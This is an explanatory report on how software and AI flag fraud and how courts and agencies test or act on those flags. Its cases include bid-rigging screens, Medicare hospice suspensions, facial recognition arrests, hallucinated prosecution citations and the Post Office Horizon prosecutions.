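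Community detection looks for groups with more edges inside them than chance would produce. Splitting the suppliers into one group of Alder, Birch and Cedar and another of Dogwood, Elm and Fir puts six of the seven edges (86%) inside a group. If the edges were placed at random but each company kept the same number, the expected share would be 50%. The software would therefore probably separate the two groups, which is correct if the shared building is a coincidence but not if a single fraudster controls all six companies.

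A graph neural network, a type of machine-learning model, scores each node partly by its neighbours. In a much simplified version, Alder starts with a suspicion score of 1 and the others with 0, and in each round each company's score becomes the average of its own and its neighbours' scores. After one round, Birch has 0.33 and Cedar 0.25. After two rounds, Dogwood has 0.06, only because of its address. A real model also weighs features such as billing growth, as a supervised risk score does. It still passes information along the edges in much the same way, so a false edge can change the scores of companies several steps away.

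### Screens for bid rigging

Competition authorities face a similar problem when companies secretly agree who will win a public contract. In cover bidding, the other firms submit bids they intend to lose, so the winner appears to have beaten real competitors. This is hard to detect from a single tender because honest tenders also have losing bids.

One common screen for collusion is the coefficient of variation, which *Collusion Detection with Graph Neural Networks* (2024) defines as the standard deviation of the bids in a tender divided by their mean. Bids of $900,000, $1 million and $1.1 million have a coefficient of 10%. If the firms agree that one will win with a bid of $1 million and the others will deliberately lose with bids of $1.03 million and $1.06 million, the coefficient falls to about 3%. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) found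 that collusion cut the coefficient by about half in Swiss cartels and by about two thirds in Italian and Japanese ones.

The screen infers collusion from its effect on bids, as *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) points out, and other causes can have the same effect. Honest bids may also be close together if all the firms buy asphalt from the same plant. A cartel that knows about the screen can spread its cover bids further apart to avoid being flagged.

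Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, combined such statistics with a graph in which each node is a tender and tenders with many of the same bidders have a strong link. If firms 1 to 4 bid for one contract and firms 2 to 5 for another, three of the five firms bid for both, which gives a similarity of 0.6. The link weakens as the time between the tenders grows. The researchers trained the model on all but one of the markets in their sample, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every market. Imhof works at the Swiss Competition Commission, but the paper does not represent its views.

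Across eight markets in Switzerland and the Japanese region of Okinawa, the model classified 91% of tenders correctly on average. A set of standard machine-learning models that considered each tender separately managed 76%. When the researchers added Brazil, Finland and Sweden, the graph model's average fell to 84%, and the errors differed greatly between markets:

| Market left out of training | Competitive tenders wrongly flagged | Collusive tenders missed |
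|---|---|---|
| Finland | 98 of 310 (32%) | 29 of 161 (18%) |
| Swiss market C | 13 of 274 (5%) | 87 of 262 (33%) |
| Swiss market D | 23 of 38 (61%) | 5 of 172 (3%) |
| Okinawa C | 53 of 143 (37%) | 11 of 220 (5%) |

Outsiders submitted 44% of the bids in Swiss market C during the cartel period, which probably hid the cartel's pattern. In Okinawa C, some of the flags counted as wrong may be right, because earlier research suggests that firms there kept rigging bids after the authorities intervened. The most worrying case is Swiss market D, where all 17 firms belonged to the cartel, so the few competitive tenders had nearly the same bidders as the rigged ones. Imhof and colleagues think that information from the rigged tenders spread to the competitive ones through the graph. In the eight-market test, the graph model wrongly flagged 18 of this market's 38 competitive tenders, while the models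 that ignored neighbours flagged 13.

The averages also somewhat overstate how well the model would work in a new market. The researchers tried dozens of training settings, whose average accuracy on the eight markets ranged from 79% to 91%, and reported the best one in detail. An agency applying the model to a new market could not choose settings by their accuracy there. In the Finnish test, about a third of the tenders were collusive. If only 5% were, and the error rates stayed the same, about 12% of flags would be correct.

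### Who keeps losing to whom

Many governments do not publish losing bids, but the method Villamil and Kertész (2026) used in *Recurrent losers* needs only the names of the bidders and the winner. They studied 200,065 contracts from district offices of the Philippine public works department between 2017 and 2025, and looked for firms that won unusually often when a particular rival also bid.

The test assumes that every bidder in a tender has the same chance of winning. If two firms meet in ten five-bidder tenders, each should win about two. The chance that a given firm wins eight or more is about one in 13,000. In one district, two firms met in 171 tenders, and one won 164 while the other won none.

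The researchers tested 245,368 such relationships. Because so many tests would produce thousands of striking results by chance, they applied a correction intended to keep chance results to about 5% of those reported. This left 8,728 relationships. Even those that are not due to chance may not involve collusion. The test assumes that all bidders are equally strong, so it would also flag a firm that repeatedly beats the same rival because it has cheaper equipment or a nearby quarry. Villamil and Kertész accept this and say that their method cannot establish collusion. They chose not to estimate each firm's strength from past wins because those wins may have been rigged.

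They then drew an arrow from each regular loser to the firm it lost to. In some districts, each loser was linked to only one winner. In the most interconnected districts, several winners shared a pool of losers, and 70% of the firms that appeared only as losers had never won a contested tender in that district. A former official has testified that losing contractors received payments known as *sahod*, or salary, which would explain why a firm keeps bidding without winning. The official also said that some bidders were legitimate.

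The public works department has referred three of its district offices to the competition authority for suspected bid rigging. Two were among the twelve offices with the largest share of tenders involving a flagged relationship in 2023–2025. The third was close to the average. This is encouraging, but three offices are a small sample, and a referral does not establish that bid rigging occurred. The researchers suggest that investigators start with the 20 offices in the top tenth.

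### When an association ends a Medicare enrolment

*Medicare, Medicaid, and Children's Health Insurance Programs* (Federal Register, 2019) gave CMS the power to revoke a provider's Medicare enrolment over an affiliation that poses an "undue risk of fraud, waste, or abuse". An affiliation can be an ownership stake of 5% or more, a partnership, or a management role, and a hospice's medical director counts as a manager. The affiliated company must have had a "disclosable event", such as an unpaid Medicare debt, a revocation or a payment suspension. A suspension is provisional, so a provider can lose its enrolment over ties to a company before anyone has found a violation.

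The regulation, eCFR's *Disclosure of affiliations*, covers affiliations from the previous five years. CMS must consider how long the affiliation lasted, how close it was, and whether it existed at the time of the event. CMS can also act on affiliations that the provider has not reported. According to the American Health Law Association's *Risk Management and Governance Implications*, CMS looks for affiliations in its own data before it asks a provider to disclose any. An ordinary database search can find them, and the cases described below relied on enrolment records, not on a model's output.

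The Congressional Research Service's *Program Integrity in the Medicare Hospice Benefit* (2026) counts 149 hospice revocations in 2025. Affiliation was the only ground for 35 of them, and all 35 hospices received a ten-year ban on re-enrolling, the usual maximum. Eighteen other revocations had several grounds.

CMS has good reason to look at associations, because someone who loses one enrolment can continue through another company or through a nominal owner like those in the Florida case. The law firm Shumaker reports CMS's estimate that Medicare paid $20.7 billion over five years to providers with risky affiliations, although some of that money presumably paid for genuine care. Medical directors also have a direct part in hospice billing, because they certify that patients probably have six months or less to live.

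That argument is stronger in some cases than in others. In Ritu Khanna's case, the affiliation coincided with a failure of her own. She was medical director of an Arizona hospice whose first ten claims all failed review, six of them because the records did not support a terminal prognosis. She called her role "brief and insignificant", but an administrative law judge at HHS, the US health department, replied in March 2026 that it should not have been, since checking those records was her job.

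OneCare Hospice in Nevada was linked more indirectly, through its medical director, Charles McSwain. He held the same post at another hospice, PHHC, which lost its Medicare enrolment after reviewers rejected nine of ten claims. In September 2025 a Medicare contractor revoked OneCare's enrolment as well. OneCare objected that McSwain saw only 14% of its patients, that no audit had suggested any wrongdoing by the hospice, and that it had since dismissed him. The HHS judge upheld the revocation in July 2026, blaming PHHC's rejected claims on McSwain's failings as medical director. But CMS had argued that dismissing him could not undo the revocation because the reason for it was PHHC's conduct, not his. These explanations do not fit together well, because dismissing McSwain should have reduced the risk if he was its source, and it is hard to see how the risk reached OneCare if he was not.

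A link can also rest on a record that the person disputes. A California doctor named Petrossian said that a hospice had listed him as its medical director without his knowledge. In a 2025 decision, an HHS judge found his evidence insufficient and relied on the hospice's enrolment filing. He had submitted material meant to show that someone could have faked his electronic signature, but she excluded it because it was late. Petrossian lost his Medicare enrolment, and his medical group lost its enrolment too. CMS reasoned that he and the group could "easily" repeat the hospice's billing behaviour. Entity resolution software could not have settled the dispute, because it can correctly match a name to a filing that is false.

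Three health care lawyers describe the wider objections in a Bloomberg Law opinion article, *Medicare Crackdown on Hospice Affiliations Threatening Providers* (2026). They write that private contractors impose these sanctions before any hearing, sometimes on doctors who worked a few hours a month. They also report providers' complaints that CMS rarely carries out the required analysis of risk. Each revocation also becomes a disclosable event that can endanger the next affiliated provider. The lawyers give examples but no counts, so their article does not show how common such cases are. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress examine how CMS identifies undue risk. The most useful evidence would compare how often affiliated and unaffiliated providers later prove to have billed improperly.

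A provider who wants to appeal first asks CMS to reconsider, then goes to an administrative law judge, then to the department's appeals board, and only then to a federal court. The administrative law judge hears the facts afresh but must uphold the revocation if CMS proves a legal ground for it. The judge cannot weigh mitigating circumstances, although CMS can, and cannot shorten the ten-year ban.

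The revocation normally stays in force during an appeal. A doctor named Lee lost his enrolment in June 2025 because of his affiliation with a hospice, and CMS did not issue its reconsidered decision until February 2026. He asked a federal court to intervene, but it dismissed his case in March because he had not finished the agency's appeal process. In April the judge in that process ruled that she had no authority to suspend the sanctions while he appealed (HHS, 2026).

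## How prosecutors use machine output and how courts test it

In a large fraud investigation, the evidence can include millions of emails, invoices and phone messages, far more than lawyers can read before trial. Investigators and prosecutors increasingly use software to sort this material, and language models to summarise it and draft documents. If the case is contested, a court may have to decide how much to trust the software's output.

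### Searching for material that helps the defence

Prosecutors in England and Wales must give the defence any material from the investigation that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution's case or assisting the defendant's. This duty is called disclosure. Police first list the relevant material they do not plan to use as evidence, and the prosecutor works from that list.

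In *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), the Home Office's response to two independent reviews, the British government agreed to amend the disclosure code of practice so that nobody has to examine every item by hand. Police could use technology to find relevant material and identify what might help the defence, and prosecutors could use it when making the final decision on disclosure. The government will also pilot software that helps write the disclosure lists. Most police forces already have AI tools that redact text, and ministers have promised £115 million over three years for AI and automation in policing.

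The case for using AI to review evidence is mainly about volume, since around 20,000 devices may be waiting for analysis at any time. In a trial by Avon and Somerset Police, reported in 2024, a program called Söze reviewed the evidence in 27 complex cases in 30 hours. By one estimate, a person would have needed up to 81 years. But the time saved does not show how many important documents the program missed, which is much harder to measure.

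Suppose police seize a million documents, of which 2,000 would help the defence. The software passes 50,000 to a lawyer and sets aside the other 950,000. If it catches 90% of the helpful documents, 200 remain among those set aside, or about one in 4,750. A careful prosecutor might check these by reading a random sample of 1,500, but would have about a 73% chance of finding none of the 200. From an empty sample, the prosecutor could conclude with 95% confidence only that the software had set aside no more than about 1,900 helpful documents.

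People also miss documents, especially late in a long review, so the software may well do better than the lawyers it replaces. But it matters to a defendant which documents are missing. For the physiotherapy clinic suspected of billing for imaginary sessions, the crucial document might be an email in which the practice across town offered to send over its patients and four therapists. Software told to look for documents about false claims could rank that email very low because it does not mention billing.

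The government calls the technology an aid to professional judgment and promises a protocol on testing and record-keeping. It is still considering proposals that prosecutors disclose more about the tools they use in each case. The review recommends that the defence be able to object to the search method, but that it do so early and link the objection to its own statement of the issues. That is difficult for lawyers who do not know what the software was set to search for. Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics* reports that experts expect the changes to alter how prosecutors and defence lawyers fight cases, and the search instructions seem a likely subject of dispute.

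### When the software drafts the case

A high risk score gives a prosecutor a reason to investigate the clinic, but no text for a charging document. A language model can supply that text. If a prosecutor asks for a timeline and a memo, the model might describe the jump in billing and the sixteen-hour days, and add that the owner had told the bookkeeper to "get everything in by Friday".

Every one of those statements could be accurate and cite the right page. If the model left out the email about the four extra therapists, the memo would still lead to the wrong conclusion, and a prosecutor who checked every reference would find no mistake. With a score, she has to find the reasons herself, but a memo comes with the facts already selected and connected, and she can adopt its reasoning by signing it. To discover the omission, she would have to go back to the file and look for an innocent explanation,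 which is much of the work the memo was meant to save. An office could reduce the risk by asking a colleague who has not seen the memo to write the best case for the defence from the same documents. A second model could do this too, though it might miss the same email.

Drafting software can also shape a case before it reaches the prosecutor. Some American police officers use programs that turn body camera audio into a report. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told local police that it would not accept reports written this way, partly because an officer might swear to a mistake he had not noticed. The software also may not save time as promised. In a randomised trial at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, published the same year, such software did not make officers faster. Newer models may be more accurate and save more time.

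### Invented citations in prosecution filings

A language model can also cite a court decision that does not exist or misstate what a real one held. Such errors, known as hallucinations, are easier to catch than omissions because anyone with a legal database can look up the case.

The longest-running dispute concerns the district attorney's office in Nevada County, California. Civil Rights Corps, which is seeking sanctions against the office, reports in *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* that defence lawyers found false citations in one of the office's briefs and then serious citation errors in three other cases. The office told YubaNet, a local news site, that a prosecutor had used AI to prepare one filing, which it withdrew once it discovered the errors. The cause of the other errors was less clear. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, quoted an explanation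 that a prosecutor had confused several real cases she had open in different browser tabs.

In January 2026 the California Supreme Court ordered a court of appeal to consider sanctions. The Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court steps in on AI-hallucinated prosecutor brief* (2026) reports that this was the first case of its kind to reach the justices. The following month the prosecutor's office admitted that the citations bore "all the markings" of AI hallucinations. In August the court of appeal said it intended to appoint a referee to take evidence and establish what had happened.

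Other courts have acted faster. ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* reports that Georgia's Supreme Court barred an assistant district attorney from appearing before it for six months after she repeatedly filed wrong or fictitious citations in a murder case. In Kenosha, Wisconsin, a judge struck a filing because the district attorney had not disclosed the use of AI and had cited false authorities. The judge also dismissed two criminal cases, but FOX6's *Kenosha County DA sanctioned; AI use called into question* reports that this was because they should never have been sent to trial. Penn (2026) reports in *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* that a federal prosecutor's filing in North Carolina contained fabricated quotations, and that a magistrate judge found the prosecutor then made "false or misleading statements"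 about how they got there.

These are only the cases that somebody noticed, so they do not show how common the problem is. In Nevada County, the defence argued that the public defender has less than half the district attorney's budget and that neither the public defender nor the trial judges can check every case cited in every filing. A sanction may make prosecutors more careful in future, but it does not help a defendant who has already lost a motion because of a false citation that nobody looked up.

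### Why a face match is only a lead

Police can act on a wrong output long before a lawyer files anything. Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, compares that list with those for photographs in a database, and returns the photographs with the most similar lists. American police departments that use it generally treat a match as a lead, which is not enough by itself to establish probable cause for an arrest.

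The arithmetic supports this rule. Suppose the database holds ten million photographs and the software wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a million. Even if the thief is not in the database, a search will return about ten strangers. They will look like the thief because the software selects for resemblance, so a witness who remembers the thief's face may well pick the same stranger the software did. A photo lineup is therefore poor corroboration, since it largely repeats the software's identification. Stolen goods in the suspect's home or phone records that place him at the scene would be independent evidence.

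In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the security video to an old driving licence photograph of him. The match report carried a warning that it was an investigative lead and did not amount to probable cause. A detective then put the photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the same video. Williams spent about thirty hours in custody. Three years later Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after software matched her face and the victim picked her from a photo lineup. Prosecutors dropped both cases.

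Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone solely because of a face match, or because of a match followed directly by a lineup. Officers need independent and reliable evidence connecting a matched person to the crime before they put that person in a lineup. The city also agreed to train its officers and to review the cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

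The ban on going straight from a face match to a lineup is the settlement's most useful term, because a rule that only calls for "additional evidence" would have allowed both arrests. But the settlement binds only Detroit. Maryland requires corroboration by statute, while many other places rely on departmental policy. Such policies are hard to enforce if officers describe the lineup in a warrant application but omit the earlier face match.

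### The Post Office prosecutions

The best-known failure to test machine output in court involved Horizon, an accounting system that did not use AI. From 1999 Britain's Post Office installed Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. The system recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If it showed £30,000 and the subpostmaster counted £26,000, either £4,000 was missing or Horizon's figure was wrong. The Post Office generally assumed that money was missing. It demanded repayment and prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting, acting as alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor at once.

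Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its output as evidence. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997 because prosecutions could fail on technicalities, and the repeal, which the Post Office had wanted, took effect in 2000. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts now presume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

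A subpostmaster therefore had to produce some evidence of a fault, but the error logs belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her expert suggested several ways Horizon might have failed, but he never saw Fujitsu's log of known errors. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution, and cross-examination did not expose the faults. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. Many others pleaded guilty to false accounting, often to avoid a theft charge, so no court examined the software in their cases.

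Horizon's faults emerged through a civil action by 555 subpostmasters, who together had enough money and enough cases to obtain records that individual defendants could not. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls. According to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, the system's unreliability would not have come to light without that litigation, because earlier challenges had failed to rebut the presumption.

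More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette, though other accounts give this as the number prosecuted. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one judgment, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute. The act does not cover the roughly 100 cases that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) brought against subpostmasters with the Post Office's support. *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Computer Weekly, July 2026) reported that campaigners were still waiting for the department to review these cases.

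The Ministry of Justice has blamed the injustice on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence. That is partly right, since an honest prosecutor would have handed over the error log. But the presumption that Horizon worked made those failures much less risky for the Post Office. If the Post Office had needed to prove that the system worked, it could have lost the case by withholding the log. Instead, the defendant had to find the fault, so withholding the log helped the Post Office win.

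### Where reform of the presumption stands

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the rule. When no proposal followed, members of the House of Lords tried to change the law through an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill*. The first version of the amendment would simply have restored section 69.

Section 69 would have helped defendants in the Horizon cases less than it appears. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then England's highest court, held that prosecutors could satisfy the section with evidence from a store detective who knew the shop's tills but was not a computer expert. A Post Office manager who had used Horizon every day without trouble might have met the same standard.

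A stricter rule would put its own burden on the courts, which can't hear a software engineer in every speeding case. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) notes that computer evidence now appears in everything from complex frauds to high-volume driving cases. Supporters of reform point to other countries. According to a minister's letter that Lord Arbuthnot summarised in March 2026, France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires a system to meet formal test protocols. He added in the debate, which Westminster Brief reproduces, that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt.

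The peers withdrew a redrafted amendment that month because the minister preferred to act through court rules and guidance for prosecutors. On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *Minutes* (2026) record concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of making prosecutors prove in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The next amendments, the *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* made on 29 June, did not alter the hearsay rules, where the change would belong, so the presumption remains in force.

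The committee's draft may also fail to address the central problem. Its stated purpose is to promote compliance with two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, one concerning business records and the other requiring proof that information a person entered into a machine was accurate. In the Horizon cases, the subpostmaster could enter every sale correctly and the software could still get the total wrong. Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how people could challenge such an error without proper access to the system, and called the planned change a "quick fix", according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

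The Post Office is opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran on floppy disks. The defendant has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result. Lord Beamish told the House that there were probably fewer than 30 Capture cases.

Whether the computer was "operating correctly" may be the wrong question for AI. Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded to the ministry, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated because many newer systems produce probabilities. Facial recognition software that wrongly matches one pair in a million may be working as its developers intended when it picks out an innocent man, so a court needs to know how often it makes false matches.

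### What American courts ask about machine evidence

US federal courts already test whether human experts' testimony is reliable. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony is based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. Judges commonly consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, and whether other specialists accept it.

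To answer such questions, the defence needs information about the software, which the developer may call a trade secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, the developer of a DNA analysis program resisted giving the defence its source code. An appeals court ordered access under a protective order, which let the defence's experts examine the code without making it public. The same court extended this approach to an investigative lead in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). Police had found a robbery suspect with facial recognition, and witnesses then picked him from photographs. The court ordered prosecutors to hand over information about the software, including its error rates, even though they planned to rely on the witnesses rather than the match. That information could help the defence show that the police had started with the wrong man. The software's list of other possible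 matches could be just as valuable, because one of them might be the robber.

A defence expert would usually learn more about a facial recognition system by testing it than by requesting its source code. The code reveals little about how a neural network will handle a particular face, because the network's behaviour depends mostly on what it learned from the training data. The expert could run the system on photographs of known people, taken in similar light and at a similar angle to the image in evidence, and count the mistakes.

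Rule 702 clearly applies if an expert relies on AI, but it may not apply if a prosecutor offers the output through a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a body of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules, gives this example and drafted Rule 707 to close the gap. The new rule would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to machine output that a party presents without an expert.

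The committee received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings. Some commentators thought there was no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. Many found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Commentators also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it.

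The redraft, discussed on 7 May 2026, covers only artificial intelligence and would require reasonable notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies that show a low error rate. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. They should also consider what records the system keeps and whether someone could reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show how the developer trained the system and that the system rarely errs.

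These questions are better than the ones English courts ask. The preference for an expert is harder to assess. Defence lawyers can cross-examine an expert, which they can't do with a program, but a Fujitsu engineer testified at Misra's trial and the verdict was still wrong. Access to the records and the system would probably have helped her more, but the committee's note lists such access as one of several considerations, not a condition of admission.

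Rule 707 is not in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. The committee decided not to put the redraft out for a second round of comment and planned to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting. In June the committee above it agreed to send the rule back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. The US Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) does not include the rule among the proposals it opened for comment in August. For now, judges have to stretch the existing rules to cover AI output offered without an expert witness.

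Even if adopted, the rule would apply only to evidence presented at trial, and most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea. The federal evidence rules also largely do not apply to arrest warrants, grand jury proceedings, or bail hearings. A state version of Rule 707 would not have prevented Williams's arrest, because the police used the face match only to get a warrant and the case never reached trial.

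## How a flag becomes a sanction without a finding

Courts can test a machine's output only in cases that reach them. An agency can stop someone's income, demand money back or seize a tax refund long before then, and many people pay or go out of business without a hearing. A flag can lead to such a sanction in at least four ways. The agency may impose a provisional measure that does as much harm as a penalty. It may let software issue the official conclusion. It may treat the flag as correct until the person disproves it. Or the law may punish small mistakes so severely that being selected for a check is enough to ruin a family.

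### Medicare stops paying hospices

In mid-April 2026, 447 hospices and 23 home health agencies in Southern California received notice that Medicare was suspending their payments. Home Health Line's *CMS contractor suspending hospice payments based on discharge rates* (2026) reports that the letters came from Qlarant, one of the regional companies that investigate fraud for CMS, and that the suspensions took effect on 15 April. By 13 May, CMS (2026) counted 773 hospices and 23 home health agencies in Los Angeles. Some later accounts round this total up to more than 800.

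Outsiders know only part of how CMS chose which hospices to suspend. Duane Morris' *U.S. Government Puts Fraud And Abuse Focus On Hospice Care In California* (2026), a law firm alert, cites reports that a federal anti-fraud task force used AI to help review billing data. Home Health Line links the suspensions to each hospice's live discharge rate (the share of departing patients who leave alive rather than die in the hospice's care) in 2025 and early 2026. Industry experts did not know what rate triggered a suspension. Comparing a rate with a threshold does not require AI, so it is unclear how much AI contributed.

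A hospice's live discharge rate is a sensible thing to look at because Medicare pays for hospice care only if a patient probably has six months or less to live. A hospice that most patients leave alive may be enrolling people who are not dying. CMS's *Medicare Enrollment Moratoria Target Home Health, Hospice, and DMEPOS Suppliers* cites a provider in Anaheim, allegedly involved in more than $9.1 million of fraudulent claims, whose live discharge rate was about 85%, nearly five times the national average.

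Lower live discharge rates have more innocent explanations. Patients can leave hospice whenever they like, and some move away or outlive their prognosis. KFF Health News' *Hospice’s Bad Reputation Amid Fraud Crisis Will Hurt Patients, Industry Experts Warn* describes Mark Vantrease, 76, who was gardening and going to his grandchildren's baseball games 11 months after doctors gave him six months to live. If his doctors concluded that he was no longer terminally ill, an honest hospice would have to discharge him, which would raise its live discharge rate.

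Small hospices can also reach a high rate by chance. Suppose each departing patient has a 17.5% chance of leaving alive, roughly the national average. Among 1,000 honest hospices with 20 departures each per year, about 15 would have a live discharge rate of 40% or more in any given year. For a hospice with 200 departures, the chance of reaching that rate is practically zero. How many honest hospices the Los Angeles screen caught therefore depends heavily on its threshold and on whether it accounted for size.

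### An allegation that needs no accuser

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave CMS the power to suspend payments when there is a "credible allegation of fraud". Foley & Lardner's *Medicare Payment Suspensions Emerge as a Key Tool in Federal Anti-Fraud Efforts* explains that the statute does not define the term, except to exclude hotline tips without further evidence. Under the regulation, an allegation can come from any source, such as hotline tips verified by further evidence, claims data mining, and patterns found through audits, civil fraud cases and investigations.

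An allegation must also have "indicia of reliability", and CMS must consult the health department's inspector general. The regulation requires someone to check a nurse's tip against other evidence, but it does not expressly require this for a pattern that software finds in the claims. The same billing data can therefore supply both the allegation and the grounds for believing it.

CMS can skip advance notice if a warning might put Medicare's money at risk. The provider may then send a written rebuttal. The regulation allows at least 15 days, although Duane Morris warns that contractors may set a shorter deadline. The provider has no administrative appeal, although providers that lose their enrolment altogether do.

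Every 180 days CMS must consider whether there is good cause to end the suspension, and it asks law enforcement to certify that the investigation is continuing. That review was due around 12 October for the first Los Angeles group. Suspensions generally last no longer than 18 months, but CMS can extend them while the inspector general considers the case or if the Department of Justice asks. Judges often dismiss legal challenges for lack of jurisdiction, though Foley & Lardner notes that a few providers have had some success in bankruptcy court.

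CMS holds the money during the investigation and later releases whatever the provider does not owe, so an honest hospice should eventually be paid, but it has to operate without the money until then. The suspended providers received $1.4 billion from Medicare in the previous year, an average of about $1.8 million each, so a 180-day suspension would withhold roughly $870,000 from the average provider. By the Bay Health, a nonprofit hospice in Northern California that KFF Health News visited, relies on Medicare for about 89% of its patients. A hospice that dependent on Medicare would need another way to pay its nurses almost immediately. CMS can choose to suspend only part of the payments, and it may release emergency funds to meet a payroll, but the provider has to persuade it to do so.

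### Why the government stops payments first

The government's best argument is speed. CMS's *Crushing Fraud through the Fraud War Room* (2026) describes a medical equipment supplier, allegedly a false front, that submitted more than $24 million in claims for orthotic braces in one day. CMS suspended it two days later and has since stopped $86 million in payments. A hearing would have taken months, by which time the owners could have moved the money abroad. Even a short delay can be very expensive in a case as large as the $4 billion catheter scheme.

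This argument is weaker for hospices. The Congressional Research Service explains that Medicare generally pays a hospice a fixed amount per patient per day, up to an annual cap that depends on the number of patients. A fraudulent hospice can still steal a great deal, but it can't easily bill for $24 million of care in a day. Of the $2.1 billion the War Room suspended in its first year, about $1.9 billion was for medical equipment and only $17 million was for hospices. Instead of stopping all payments, CMS could often review a hospice's records before each payment, as it already does for new hospices in six states.

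The government also has good reason to suspect Los Angeles hospices in particular. Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, has cited estimates that the area has about a third of the country's hospices but only 2.5% of its elderly people. Legitimate providers have also complained. In a March letter, LeadingAge (2026) and another trade group called home health billing patterns in Los Angeles County "highly indicative of fraudulent activity" and urged CMS to do more.

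*$1.3 Billion Frozen in Sweeping California Hospice Fraud Crackdown* (Delfin, 2026) reports that Oz believes at least half of the hospices in Los Angeles are frauds. If exactly half are, about 95% of the providers flagged by a screen with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be frauds, and about 40 of the 796 suspended providers would be innocent. If only a fifth are frauds, about 145 of the 796 would be innocent under the same screen. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which of these is closer to the truth.

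In *Vance-led task force cuts off $1.4B from home health, hospice providers*, Mizell and Casiano (2026) reported in mid-May that about 90% of the suspended providers had not contacted CMS since the suspensions, and that officials took this as a sign that they were not real businesses. (The $1.4 billion in the headline was the providers' Medicare income for the previous year. CMS had withheld $70 million.) The inference is reasonable for many of them, because a working hospice would normally call if its largest customer stopped paying. The head of a California hospice association told Congress in April that at many addresses nobody answered the door and months of mail had piled up.

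But the fact that 90% of the suspended providers did not respond is weak evidence about the error rate. About 80 providers did get in touch. If 70 of those were honest, and another 30 honest ones stayed silent because they were waiting for a lawyer or did not understand the letter, then 100 of the 796 suspensions were wrong. If all but ten of those who got in touch were frauds hoping to get their money released, there may have been very few mistakes. The response rate would be the same in both cases. Some providers also had little time to respond, since more than 300 of the suspensions came after the first group in April.

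The letters may also explain some of the silence. CAHSAH's *Capitol Corner* (2026), a newsletter from a California trade association, reported that some providers had received no formal notice, that others had received payments that Medicare then took back, and that confusion about what Qlarant's letters meant was widespread. Nearly 150 providers joined the association's listening session, though not all of them were necessarily suspended. Suspended providers still had to care for their patients, and could put their state licences at risk if they transferred patients without following the required steps.

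### What happened to the suspended hospices

Measuring the error rate would require CMS to report how many of the 796 it later cleared, how many it removed from Medicare or referred for prosecution, and how many closed before the investigation ended. These counts do not appear to be public. In August the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could require a report on whether CMS had suspended any hospices unduly and whether patients had lost access to care.

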